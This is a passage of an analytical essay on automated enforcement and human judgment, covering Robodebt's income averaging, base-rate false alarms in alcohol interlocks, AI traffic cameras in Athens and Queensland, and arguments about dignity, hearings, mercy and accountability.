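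Wang and colleagues conclude that enforcement technology is better understood as the rule itself than as an approximation of it, and that evaluators should ask how people experience it. This is persuasive as a description, because a batter has to deal with the strike zone the machine enforces, even if the rulebook defines it differently. It works less well for judging a system. If the technology is the rule, nobody can say that the technology has got the rule wrong. A baseball league can accept that because it owns both the rulebook and the cameras, but a government department usually has no power to change a statute by writing software.

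### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme known as Robodebt from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. People had to report their income while they were receiving benefits, and the scheme compared those reports with tax office data by a method called income averaging. This method took a person's earnings for the whole year and assumed that the person had earned them at a steady rate. According to ANU Reporter, a university magazine, the scheme then based the debt on the difference between this average and the income the person had reported.

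As a simplified example of what goes wrong, suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar the recipient earns in that fortnight. A man earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year and doesn't claim the benefit. He then loses his job and claims it for the remaining 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no earnings. He is entitled to the full $600 for each of those fortnights.

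His income for the year is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. The system therefore counts $1,000 of income in each fortnight he was out of work. On that basis, his benefit should have been $500 lower each fortnight, so he appears to owe $6,500 over 13 fortnights when he actually owes nothing.

Every figure in the example is accurate. The tax office has the right total, the man's reports are true and the computer divides correctly. The fault lay in a rule that treated an average as evidence of what somebody earned in a particular fortnight. The system did not measure his fortnightly income, and a more precise annual figure would still have produced a false debt. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the method for the later public inquiry, writes in Austaxpolicy that it was least suited to people without standard full-time hours. Students were especially exposed because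 the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, Mortgage Business reports. The government collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, according to Mamamia's *'Crude and cruel.' The Robodebt report has been released*. A single official who misunderstood averaging could not have done nearly as much damage.

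The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023. Tribunal members also rejected income averaging in numerous individual cases, as Community Legal Centres Australia points out in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the department kept using it. Later review can correct the decision for the person who appeals without changing the rule for everyone else.

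The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from mothers whose children had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. It found that there appeared to be elements of misfeasance in public office, the civil wrong of abusing official power, and in a sealed chapter it recommended referring several people for prosecution, as JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) reports. It also criticised Scott Morrison, a former prime minister, for not properly looking into income averaging when he was social services minister. The flaw was hardly an innocent translation error, since Escher and colleagues cite an account in which the developers could have used standards that lawyers and officials had proposed, but chose a design that saved money.

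The government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced the averaged debts to zero. In June 2026 a court approved a further settlement, the largest in an Australian class action. The total cost to the government is more than A$2.4 billion, well above the sum it had claimed from the debtors, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Three months later Parliament passed a bill to protect the payments from income tests, as OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records. About 125,000 people stood to benefit, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

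### When every breach counts

Robodebt broke the law, but legal scholars since the 2000s have asked a harder question about perfect enforcement: should a system catch every breach even when it applies the law correctly? Christina Mulligan's *Perfect Enforcement of Law* (2008) is an early example, and Hartzog and colleagues make the fullest argument that systems should not.

They argue that most existing laws were written when somebody had to notice a violation, investigate it and take it to court. Legislators could write broad prohibitions with stiff penalties because they expected officials to pursue only a fraction of the cases. Automation reduces the cost of each case to almost nothing, and the same laws then impose a burden that nobody voted for. The commuter with more than 500 tickets drove a route with at most two police cars on any day, and often none.

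If the police catch one speeder in a hundred and the fine is $200, speeding costs the driver an average of $2 each time. Cameras that catch everyone raise that average to $200 without any change in the law. A legislature could respond by cutting the fine, though perhaps not all the way to $2, or by raising the speed at which the cameras start to issue tickets. Many speed cameras already ignore the first few miles an hour above the limit. When a system prevents the violation, as a lock does, there is no fine to cut, which may be one reason Hartzog thinks perfect prevention is even more problematic than perfect enforcement.

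Detecting every violation also turns leniency into a policy that officials have to defend. A police force that overlooks most speeding because it has too few officers hasn't decided to spare any particular driver, but once a computer lists every driver who sped, leaving them alone is a deliberate choice. Hartzog and colleagues ask whether a legal system can knowingly ignore so many recorded violations without undermining itself. They would prefer not to write principles of forgiveness into the machine, so they look for ways to keep the list incomplete.

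The proposed solution is to conserve inefficiency, meaning that a government that automates one stage of enforcement should keep or add a proportionate amount of human work and unpredictability at another. Iowa City drafted an extreme version, an ordinance that forbids automated traffic enforcement unless an officer is present, witnesses the offence and personally hands over the ticket. In Modesto, California, officer Steve Silva spent a few hours each morning checking about 40 possible red-light violations and rejected around a fifth of them. Many of his reasons concerned the evidence, such as a poor photograph, but he also dismissed cases that were "just real close".

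Hartzog and colleagues also count legal limits on surveillance, such as the authorisation police need for a wiretap, and countermeasures by the public, such as masks that defeat facial recognition. They think governments should sometimes leave these countermeasures legal.

The principle is right that easier enforcement changes what a law does, but it conflates how many people the system punishes with whether it spares the right ones. Inefficiency alone changes only the number. If a city has too few officers to check its photographs and drops half of them at random, a driver who was rushing a child to hospital has the same chance of escape as one who was showing off. Only someone who looks at each case and has permission to excuse it can deliberately spare the first driver and not the second. Countermeasures may do worse than chance, since they mostly help people with the skill and motive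 to hide. Hartzog and colleagues also don't offer a way to measure how much inefficiency would be proportionate.

They also argue that a society needs some room for people to break the law. Bad laws often change because people disobey them in public, and a system that prevents every breach prevents that disobedience too. This argument is strong for laws that are open to serious moral dispute but weak for murder. They quote Jonathan Zittrain, who concedes that few people would choose to tolerate murder if they could prevent it by design.

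### Why not repeal the bad rules?

A critic can answer that bad rules should be changed instead of left to officials not to enforce. A speed limit that is too low should be raised, and an unjust law should be repealed. Leaving a bad law on the books and trusting officials not to use it makes everyone a potential offender whose safety depends on an official's mood.

There is good evidence that police show mercy unevenly. *The value of remorse* (2011) surveyed drivers in the United States and Canada whom the police had stopped for speeding. Those who reported saying something like "I'm sorry" received lower fines, even though an apology doesn't make the speeding less dangerous. Hartzog and colleagues themselves quote the law professor Elizabeth Joh, who describes how traffic stops based on race humiliate individual drivers and, when repeated often enough, alienate whole communities. Selective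 enforcement can also protect a bad law, because people with influence rarely feel its effects and so have little reason to campaign against it.

This argument is convincing for laws that are tolerable only when enforced leniently. If a city doesn't want to punish drivers who are three miles an hour over the limit, it can publish that margin and apply it to everybody. The argument also holds for a coded rule that misstates the law, as Robodebt's did. The remedy is to switch the system off and fix it, and people shouldn't have to rely on a sympathetic official instead.

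Repeal helps much less in the case of the woman escaping her attacker. The ban on drunk driving is a good law, and abolishing it because of her case would be absurd. The legislature could add an exception for people in danger, but then someone would have to judge whether she was in danger, and the next case would involve a wildfire or a flooded road. Legislatures can and should write better exceptions, but they will never list them all. Hartzog and colleagues trace this point to Plato's *Statesman*, which argues that people and their actions differ too much for any simple law to be best for everyone at all times.

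*When logic lays down the law* (2018) discusses a proposal to make the code itself the law, so that the two could never disagree. It notes that defendants could then no longer argue that a court should read the law differently in an unusual case, because an algorithm allows only one reading. They could only challenge the law itself, and a single motorist is in no position to win that challenge in the short time before a hearing.

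Repeal also takes time and political strength. When American cars refused to start until the driver fastened the seat belt, this inconvenienced a large part of the electorate, and Congress soon acted. Robodebt affected people who were or had been on welfare, and it lasted more than four years, about three of them after criticism had become intense. A government that relies on repeal to correct its automated systems will therefore be slower to correct those that harm the poor. Tribunal members could see much earlier that averaging was wrong, but they had power only over the case in front of them. If their repeated decisions had automatically suspended the scheme until the department could defend its method, most of the people who received false debts might never have received one.

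## How well can a system tell what is happening?

Robodebt got people's debts wrong even though its figures were right. Most automated systems must also handle incomplete or mistaken information, and how much this matters depends on what they have to establish. Measuring a car's speed is fairly easy. Recognising a phone in the driver's hand is harder, and finding out whether the driver was calling an ambulance is harder still.

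### Measurement, recognition and context

A speed camera or a breathalyser measures a physical quantity. Engineers can test it at a known speed or with a known amount of alcohol and compare the reading with the true value. NHTSA, for example, has built a prototype that imitates the breath of a drunk person, so that testers can repeat the same exhalation. Tests like these give a margin of error, which authorities can allow for when they decide how far over the limit a driver must be.

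Seat belts and phones have no such scale. Developers train recognition software on large numbers of labelled photographs, and the software classifies new ones by the patterns it learned. It may do very well on the developers' test photographs and worse on another road, where the sun is lower or more drivers wear black. Stavros Konstantinidis, a transport expert quoted in the Greek newspaper To Vima, also thinks cameras can detect speeding and red-light violations more accurately than offences inside the car, where the result depends on shadows, colours and the angle of the camera.

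Context estimation can fail even if every sensor works and the software recognises every object, because different situations can leave the same record. No analysis of that record can then tell them apart. A man rushing to his injured daughter may drive past the camera the same way as a man late for a film. A car also looks the same whether the owner lent it to the driver or the driver took it without asking.

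Another sensor sometimes supplies the missing context. If a police officer is waving cars through a red light, a wider camera angle can bring the officer into view, and the system then only has to recognize the officer's signal. But a road camera cannot record an owner's earlier agreement to lend someone the car.

### Why rare offences cause false alarms

Even a very accurate detector can be wrong half the times it goes off if the thing it detects is rare. Suppose people start their cars a million times, and the driver is impaired in 1,000 of those cases. A detector catches 99 percent of the impaired drivers and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the sober ones. It stops 990 impaired drivers, but it also stops 999 of the 999,000 sober ones, so about half of the drivers it stops are sober.

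To get the general formula, let b be the base rate, s the share of impaired drivers that the detector catches, and f the share of sober drivers that it wrongly flags. The share of triggers that are correct is then:

b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

When the base rate b is small, the false-positive rate f matters far more than the sensitivity s. In the example, catching every impaired driver instead of 99 percent would add ten correct stops, while wrongly flagging 1 percent of sober drivers instead of 0.1 percent would add almost 9,000 mistaken stops.

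The table shows the results for a million starts. In every row, the detector catches 99 percent of impaired drivers. The last row uses the national estimates that NHTSA cites, which come to roughly 560 impaired trips per million.

| Impaired drivers | Sober drivers wrongly flagged | Correct triggers | False triggers | Share of triggers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 990 | 999 | 50% |
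| 1,000 | 1% | 990 | 9,990 | 91% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 99,000 | 900 | 1% |
| 560 | 0.1% | 554 | 999 | 64% |

The third row might describe people with drunk-driving convictions, if 10 percent of their attempts to start the car involved alcohol. The detector is the same as in the first row, but about 99 percent of its triggers are correct. So although the evidence suggests that interlocks work well for convicted offenders, the same device could perform much worse if it were installed in everybody's car.

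The detector in the last row would keep the car from starting about once a year for somebody who drives 1,000 times a year and never drinks. For nine out of ten triggers to be correct at that base rate, the detector could wrongly flag only about one sober start in 16,000.

This arithmetic treats all sober drivers as equally likely to set off the detector, which is too pessimistic for a good alcohol sensor. A sensor that is sometimes off by 0.01 grams per decilitre will misjudge many drivers at 0.075, just under the American limit of 0.08, but it will hardly ever misjudge one who has drunk nothing. Its false positives would mostly be people who had been drinking, and Rich was fairly relaxed about stopping them. Software that judges drivers by their eyes or steering, however, may also flag people who have drunk nothing but are tired or ill.

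False alarms may also affect the same people repeatedly. If a driver has a drooping eyelid that the software mistakes for a sign of drunkenness, trying again five minutes later won't help. An average of one refusal a year could mean that most drivers never have a problem and a few cannot rely on their cars at all.

The share of triggers that are false also rises when the lock deters impaired drivers. If it deters half of the 1,000 impaired drivers in the first row from trying to drive, correct triggers fall to 495 while false ones stay at about 1,000. Two thirds of the triggers are now false, although the sensor is as good as before and fewer drunk people are at the wheel.

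### The American mandate

Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, the legal basis for the American mandate, lets a carmaker measure the driver's blood alcohol, monitor the driver's performance, or do both. Monitoring performance is closer to context estimation.

A working system could save many lives. NHTSA counts 12,429 deaths in 2023 crashes involving at least one driver with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 or higher, about 30 percent of all US road deaths that year.

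NHTSA has been working on the measurement approach since 2008 with a non-profit group, the Automotive Coalition for Traffic Safety. They are developing one sensor that measures alcohol in the driver's breath and another that detects it through the skin when the driver touches the sensor. Several states have put breath sensors in government vehicles as a test, but these are "directed" sensors, which need the driver's cooperation, and the law requires a passive one. A passive breath sensor also has to distinguish a sober driver's breath from that of drunk passengers in the same car.

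The monitoring approach uses cameras and data about how the car is moving. Driver-monitoring cameras are becoming common in new cars, but NHTSA found that most are meant to detect drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness. They may be a useful start, since a car should respond when a driver passes out for any reason. But the software may correctly detect that something is wrong with the driver and misidentify the cause. In its February 2026 report to Congress, NHTSA mentioned only one announcement of an effort to bring a monitoring system for alcohol impairment into production cars.

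The same report calls the error rate around the legal limit unacceptably high. NHTSA has not decided how accurate a system must be, but it knows of no technology whose makers claim to come close to 99.9 percent. The detector in the illustration, which is wrong half the time, is therefore better than any NHTSA knows of.

Federal safety law also favours measurement, because a standard must include an objective test that lets a manufacturer know for certain, when it certifies a car, whether the car would pass. Simulated breath works well for such a test, but a drunk person's face and eye movements are harder to simulate. NHTSA says that monitoring systems would need further test tools and procedures.

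Supporters of the mandate are more optimistic. The *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) from Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) states that the technology "already exists today" and is neither a breathalyser nor an interlock. The claim that it already exists is hard to reconcile with NHTSA's findings unless "exists" includes prototypes. In *Letter to NHTSA on HALT Act*, Dingell and Lujan (2025), two of the law's backers in Congress, urged the agency's new head to implement the law fully.

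Opponents call the technology a "kill switch". *Defining “Impairment”*, from the newsletter uncoveredinvestigates, describes the No Kill Switches in Cars Act, a bill that would bar federal requirements for technology that can disable vehicles remotely. The newsletter also lists opponents' worries about false positives, hacking, and misuse by governments or companies. *Ready for Your Next Car to Decide if You're Too Impaired*, in The Dallas Express, reports that House members rejected an attempt to block the mandate's funding in January 2026 as part of this dispute.

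Section 24220 defines the technology as a system in the car that detects impairment and limits the car's operation. The definition does not include a way for somebody outside the car to turn it off, as the name "kill switch" suggests. Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* and Hughes (2026), in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*, reject the rumour that such switches will arrive in 2027. The opponents' other worries are more reasonable. NHTSA lists cybersecurity and privacy among the issues it must settle before proposing a rule, and a sober driver whose car will not start has the same problem whether the car or the federal government made the decision.

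As of 24 October 2026, NHTSA had not issued or formally proposed a rule, according to *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), a column for the conservative outlet Blaze Media. The law set a deadline of November 2024 but allows up to three more years if no standard can meet the requirements of federal safety law. The agency must explain the delay to Congress every year, but its February report gave no date for a rule.

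### Empty seats in Athens

Cameras that recognise phones and seat belts are already in use, and Greece has had a difficult start with them. Police began sending out fines from a pilot network on 28 March 2026, according to *The first AI camera “tickets” have been issued* (Karagiannis, 2026). The network had a few fixed cameras in and around Athens, plus cameras on ten buses to detect cars in bus lanes. During testing, engineers had to adjust the system to distinguish drivers who ran a red light from those stuck in traffic in front of it. The cameras recorded 39,543 serious violations in about a month, and officials spoke of chaos on the roads.

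Police officers who checked later recordings found that many of the violations had never happened. To Vima reports that the system flagged a passenger for not wearing a seat belt in a car that had no passenger. The software missed seat belts hidden by dark clothes and scarves, and it mistook vaping devices for phones and head-scratching for phone calls.

The story spread internationally under headlines such as Carscoops' *AI Cameras Fined Empty Seats For Not Wearing Seatbelts*, but the word "fined" is doubtful. According to Protothema's *More than 2,400 digital traffic fines issued through Greece's smart camera system* (2026), the police say that an officer reviews every recording before a fine goes out. This prior confirmation is meant to catch false triggers, and the empty seat was probably one that an officer caught.

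The error rates reported in the press also call for caution. One traffic police unit in the Athens area had about 13,000 recorded violations from early April to mid-May and had reviewed about 5,500 of them. Officers confirmed only about 400 and rejected about 3,800 for speeding and about 1,300 for phones, seat belts and similar offences. Carscoops warns that these numbers come from leaked data. They soon led to a claim that 90 to 95 percent of the recorded violations were errors.

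That claim mixes two different faults. The rejected speeding cases relied on a car's average speed between two cameras, a method that officials thought had no clear basis in Greek law. The measurements may have been accurate, but somebody had built a rule into the system before the law allowed it, so a better camera would not have helped. Without these cases, 1,700 reviewed cases remain, of which officers confirmed 400. About three quarters therefore failed review, which is still a poor result. Carscoops also gives an approval rate of 3 percent, but this divides the 400 by all 13,000 cases, including 7,500 that nobody had reviewed yet.

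Some reported failures involved missing context. Police officials said the system might not account for officers directing traffic by hand, and Carscoops adds that a driver who pulls aside for an ambulance looks like any other driver in the wrong lane. Trifonas Tsoumanis, a lawyer quoted in To Vima, points out that a driver can explain an emergency to a traffic officer on the spot, which isn't possible with a camera.

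The official figures look much better. Across the whole network, the police issued 2,453 fines in about two months. Drivers objected to 420 and won 52 of those objections, about 2 percent of all fines. But an officer had already reviewed and approved those fines, so the figure is weak evidence about the software. It also leaves out innocent drivers who paid anyway, perhaps because they missed the deadline, which Karagiannis puts at 13 days from electronic posting in practice.

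Some of the 52 successful objections concerned unclear identification or wrong times, which a closer look at the recording might have revealed. Others came from drivers who were legally exempt from wearing a seat belt or gave health reasons. An officer could not have seen the exemption in those photographs, however closely they looked.

Officers may also have missed at least one recognition error. Interia's *Kamery z AI kontrolują ruch drogowy. Mandat za... drapanie po uchu*, a Polish report, describes an Athens camera that mistook ear-scratching for a phone call. The police cancelled the 350-euro fine after checking the footage. If the fine had already been issued by then, the check before it had missed the error.

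The cameras remain in use, and on 21 November iefimerida's *Βροχή οι κλήσεις από την AI κάμερα της Αθήνας* (2026) described a "rain" of fines from one of them. Police officials have said that checking every image by hand may become impractical once the network reaches full size.

### Two hundred million assessments in Queensland

The Australian state of Queensland already runs a much larger programme to detect phone and seat-belt offences. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the numbers for each stage in 2024:

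1. The software made 208.4 million assessments, sometimes more than one for the same photograph.
2. Staff at the private company that runs the cameras reviewed 2.7 million of these.
3. The company referred 137,000 possible offences to the state revenue office, where two people looked at each one.
4. The revenue office issued 114,000 fines, some of which it later withdrew.

The company's staff therefore discarded about 95 percent of what the software had flagged. This sounds worse than the result in Athens because the programme is deliberately cautious about what it filters out. The auditors explain that reviewing so many cases lets people check more of the software's results while its accuracy improves, and that the software had already spared the staff 98.7 percent of the work.

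These figures fit the base-rate arithmetic fairly well. The discarded flags amount to about 1.2 percent of all assessments, close to the 1 percent false-positive rate in the second row of the table, where 91 percent of triggers are false. The comparison is rough because staff may discard a photograph of a real offence if the evidence is too weak. Still, even a low error rate can cause nearly all flags to fail when the software assesses a very large number of law-abiding drivers.

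The counts do not show how many offences the software missed among the 205.7 million assessments it filtered out. The state transport department compares the software's results with human assessments every week, which could reveal some missed offences if the sample includes photographs the software filtered out. The auditors were fairly positive about these controls but criticised the department for not yet having done a full ethical risk assessment.

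A false flag in Queensland takes up a few moments of a staff member's time. If each flag had locked a car instead, there would have been more than 20 needless lockouts for every fine. Software with this accuracy is useful for choosing photographs for a person to review, but it is unsuitable for acting alone.

### What better AI can and cannot add

Tsoumanis also asked which AI model the Greek cameras use, and noted that newer systems are generally more accurate. Many of the Athens mistakes look fixable. The strongest models of late 2026 can examine a photograph in far more detail than a simple phone detector, and should often be able to tell a vape from a phone or an empty seat from a passenger in dark clothes. With video, they could also check how long the driver's hand stayed at the ear.

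Better models should also help with some kinds of context. If an ambulance is visible behind the car, or an officer is waving the car through, a model that can interpret the whole scene has a good chance of detecting this. The system could also check other records, such as ambulance locations or a register of people exempt from wearing seat belts. That would have prevented some of the Greek fines that drivers later overturned, though it would also give a traffic camera system access to people's medical exemptions.

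The Queensland figures give some idea of how much detection needs to improve. Suppose a new model made 90 percent fewer false flags and still found all 137,000 cases that the company referred. It would still make about 256,000 false flags, nearly two thirds of its total. If it made 99 percent fewer, about 84 percent of its flags would be right. An improvement of that size may well be possible for phones and seat belts, but a detector for an offence ten times rarer would have to make about a tenth as many false flags to be right equally often.

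More intelligence helps less when the relevant fact is missing from the record. A model might learn that cars speeding towards a hospital at three in the morning often carry someone who is ill. It could then excuse them all, including a driver who lives next to the hospital, while fining a father who is racing home because the babysitter has called. This would probably be fairer than ignoring emergencies altogether but, like Robodebt's income averaging, it would use a general pattern to fill in a fact about a particular person.

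Better software can also take a long time to reach cars. Automatic emergency braking has to recognise a vehicle or pedestrian ahead and brake without waiting for a person. In November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for its new braking standard from 2029 to 2031. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary. Whoever is right, progress in AI models does not by itself give carmakers a system they can certify for every car they sell.

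Accuracy may also fall once people know how the system works. Drivers who brake for a speed camera and then accelerate have learned where it measures. Others could hold a phone below the window or cover a camera inside the car. A test on volunteers who have no reason to cheat will therefore overstate how well the system performs on the people it most needs to catch.

Cheating is a particular problem when a system considers context, because the driver is often the only source of information about an emergency. Suppose a car's lock made an exception for anyone who entered a hospital as the destination. The exception would help the man whose wife is in labour, but drunk drivers would soon learn to enter a hospital too. A system with a stronger model could ask follow-up questions or detect that the car had turned away from the hospital, but by then the drunk driver would already be on the road.

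## Is there a reason for a human decision even if the machine errs less?

Better sensors and rules would resolve many of the objections to automated enforcement, but some people would still want a human to decide. Their reasons concern how a system treats the person it stops or fines, so those reasons have to hold even if the machine makes fewer mistakes.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020), a law professor at the University of Chicago, examines the reasons for requiring a human decision and concludes that none of them supports a general right to one. Huq first asks what the right would mean. People choose the data a machine learns from, set its goals and test it, so hardly any decision is purely the machine's. The right must therefore be about timing, requiring a person to consider the case after the machine has classified the individual. If officials and engineers have already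 thought carefully about drunk drivers in general, supporters of the right need to explain why a person must also consider each driver's case.

### Dignity

The argument from dignity comes mostly from the debate about weapons. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018), a post on the Red Cross committee's blog, quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who wants to ban such weapons partly for the sake of human dignity. It also quotes Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings, who called the use of force by unmanned systems in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity". Applied to coercion in general, the argument runs roughly like this:

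1. Coercing people is a serious thing to do to them, and whoever does it owes them the respect of treating it as serious.
2. That requires some grasp of what force or confinement means to the person who suffers it.
3. A machine has no such grasp.
4. A machine that decides to coerce someone therefore wrongs that person, even when the coercion is justified.

Closer to Truth's *Non-Conscious on Conscious Violence* traces the third step to consciousness. On this view, a machine might be able to respect human life in some sense but could not value it the way a conscious being can.

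Huq objects that human officials often fail the second step too. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, a powerful stranger airs people's failings, ranks them in a hurry and may dislike them. Some people would rather have a machine judge them. "Dignity" also has several meanings, and a 2011 survey found five in the opinions of the US Supreme Court alone. Germany's Constitutional Court used one of them in 2006, when it struck down a law that allowed hijacked planes to be shot down in some circumstances. The court held that this treated people as objects, even though human beings would have given the order. A human decision is therefore not enough to ensure dignity, though it might still be necessary.

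The argument is most persuasive for killing and serious violence, and weakens as the coercion gets milder. Hardly anyone feels degraded when a ticket gate stops them, even though the gate can't understand what it is like to miss a train. Some of the argument's appeal comes from the hope that an officer who sees someone in pain will stop. That is a prediction about results, and engineers could try to build a machine that stops too.

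*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Human Dignity* argues instead that people who hand complex moral decisions to machines violate the dignity of the living, because they give up a basic right and responsibility to think. This argument has the advantage of not depending on what the target feels. But it hardly applies to judging whether a car was doing 70, which involves no complex moral decision.

Asaro's work on the police depends less on dignity than the quotation suggests. In *Hands up, Don't Shoot!*, Asaro (2016) calls on researchers to stop designing robots that use violent or lethal force against people. An earlier draft, *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?*, derives four conditions from UN principles. Force must be necessary to prevent imminent death or grave injury, discriminate, and proportionate, and the police must answer to the public for it.

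The first condition requires the robot to recognise a threat. Asaro recalls the trial of the Los Angeles police officers who beat Rodney King, where experts went through the video frame by frame. King's ankle moved as he lay face down being struck, and they interpreted this as a sign that he meant to get up and fight. A programmer would have to choose a theory of what gestures mean, and a list of movements would leave out the situation that makes them threatening or harmless.

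This is a good reason to keep guns away from today's robots, but it is mainly about accuracy, and the officers and the experts who misread King's ankle were human. *Policing Police Robots* raises the possibility that suspects would suffer fewer injuries if robots helped with arrests and searches. A robot doesn't need to shoot to save itself, so it could sometimes wait when a frightened officer would fire.

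### A hearing

Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. She got the mistake corrected only because one conscientious official looked into it. The story suggests a simple argument. People know things about their own cases that the records leave out, they should be able to tell the decision-maker these things, and only a human can properly understand them.

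Huq replies by imagining a second group of applicants, the Elizabeth Taylors, whom the machine has correctly refused and who appeal anyway. A reviewer has no easy way to tell them from the Catherines, who were wrongly refused, and wealth and education may affect who appeals more than whether the machine made a mistake. Reversing correct decisions also does harm. A defendant whom the machine correctly flagged for detention may commit a violent crime if released, and money paid to someone who is not entitled to it could have gone to someone in need. If the machine often lacks the same fact, it would be better to add that fact to the data for everyone.

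That reply deals with hearings as a way to reduce errors, but a hearing may also matter in itself, because listening to people before coercing them treats their account as worth something. Huq doubts this too. He points out that most criminal defendants speak through a lawyer, so the law seems to protect the choice of a representative more than personal participation. The comparison doesn't settle much, because somebody still listens to what the lawyer says on the defendant's behalf.

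The weakest step is the claim that only a human can take in the explanation. Software can already draft the decision after a hearing. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for software to read the transcript and evidence in disputed unemployment claims and recommend a ruling, with the aim of cutting the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review each recommendation and sign it. A referee who disagreed would have to revise the document, and the agency would then investigate the discrepancy, which gives a busy referee a reason to agree. The software might therefore supply the reasons for a ruling even when a human held the hearing and signed the decision.

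Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process. Such a right would provide most of what a hearing is for, because a person could present evidence, get an answer to it and have the decision changed. Whether the listener must also be human depends on whether being heard by a machine counts as being heard, which is part of the dispute about dignity.

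A related demand is that officials judge people on their own conduct, not on what similar people do. Huq illustrates it with a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, guesses that the screen is blue, and a friend who walks past sees that it is. Both will usually be right, but only the friend's belief would have changed if the screen had been another colour. If a city fined everyone who used a certain road at night because nine in ten of them speed, it would mostly fine the guilty. But the fine would give nobody a reason to slow down, since it wouldn't depend on their speed. A speed camera, like the friend, checks the individual case. The demand is therefore a good objection to income averaging or an officer's hunch about a type of driver, but a weak objection to automation as such.

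### Mercy

One argument for a human decision is that an official can show mercy when a decision is correct under the rule but too harsh, which a machine that only applies the rule can't do. Huq answers that mercy is a gift nobody is entitled to, so it can't be the basis of a right, and that it has become rare even in criminal justice.

Nobody is entitled to mercy, but people might still have a claim to ask for it. A prisoner has no right to a pardon, yet a state that abolished pardons would take away every prisoner's chance to ask for one, including those who would never have received one. Fully automated enforcement does the same on a small scale if nobody can cancel a correctly issued fine.

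A designer could write some leniency into the code, for example by waiving every driver's first fine. But a man who ran a red light on the morning his wife died needs a person who can respond to a reason the code doesn't cover.

### Someone to answer for it

Heyns (2017) argues that the right to life requires accountability, and that it is unclear who is responsible when an autonomous weapon makes a mistake. Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) explains that, in practice, the victim has nobody to demand compensation from. For enforcement generally, the argument is that a human must make the decision because someone must answer for every act of coercion, and a machine cannot be blamed or made to pay.

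People are often held responsible for things they didn't decide. A dog's owner may have to pay if the dog bites someone, and after Robodebt the Australian government had to pay even though a computer had produced the debts. The need to hold someone responsible is therefore a reason to make an identifiable organisation liable before it switches a system on, but it isn't by itself a reason to have a person approve each case.

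Human decisions don't guarantee accountability either. Asaro notes that American police officers have often escaped charges or convictions even when a camera recorded the killing. The Policing Project wants a moratorium on police robots that use force, partly because oversight is weak and the law already shields officers from liability. Robots would make these problems worse, but the problems would remain even if an officer had to authorize each use of force.

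An overseer with no real control can make accountability worse. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, the human nearest to an automated system may take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the company behind it. Nevada's referees could end up in this position if they have five minutes to review a ruling and sign one that is wrong because the software overlooked a document.

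A human decision helps assign responsibility only if the person could realistically have decided otherwise. If they could not, their approval gives the victim the wrong person to blame. It may then be better to have no overseer, so that the manufacturer or agency cannot shift the blame to one.

### The freedom to disobey

Kerr's *Digital Locks and the Automation of Virtue* (2010) is about the locks that copyright owners put on digital works, but its argument extends to physical things. A summary of the chapter mentions a shopping cart that cannot leave the shop's land and a golf cart that cuts out when somebody drives it towards the green. Returning the shopping cart used to be a small act of consideration, but the lock leaves the shopper no choice.

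Kerr thinks people become good by developing practical wisdom, the ability to judge what a situation calls for. This takes practice in situations where they could act badly. Locks remove those situations, so a society that used them everywhere would hinder its members' moral development. The argument is about a widespread, state-backed strategy of locking things, since a lock on one shopping cart doesn't determine anyone's character.

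An obvious objection is that these lessons in self-control would put other people at risk. A pedestrian shouldn't have to risk death so that a driver can practise not driving drunk, and life offers plenty of other temptations to learn from. The argument applies better to a large number of locks against petty misbehaviour, where each prevents little harm and together they leave people with few decisions to make.

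Kerr's argument also has little to do with whether a human decides. A guard who blocks the door removes the choice just as a lock does, while a fully automated speed camera leaves drivers free to speed and take the consequences. The argument is a reason to prefer sanctions to prevention, whether or not a person approves the fine.

Locks can also take away lawful choices, a simpler objection that doesn't depend on any view about virtue. Burk and Gillespie (2006) describe someone who buys music and wants to copy it to a portable player, as the law permits. If the copyright owner hasn't programmed the lock to allow this, the buyer can make the copy only by breaking the lock.

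### The claims of people nobody protected

In 2018 Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Huq reports that the city, under pressure from the community, went back to having people decide where to look, with a far lower success rate. Families whose bad pipes stayed in the ground also had a claim on the city, though few of them could have known that the tool would have found their pipes.

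The same applies to enforcement. Someone killed by a drunk driver had at least as much at stake as a driver who wants a hearing. If a machine would prevent more of these deaths, insisting on a slower or less accurate human means accepting some of them for the sake of the procedure. These victims are easy to overlook because nobody can say afterwards which of them the machine would have saved, whereas a sober driver wrongly stranded in a car park knows about the mistake and can tell a newspaper.

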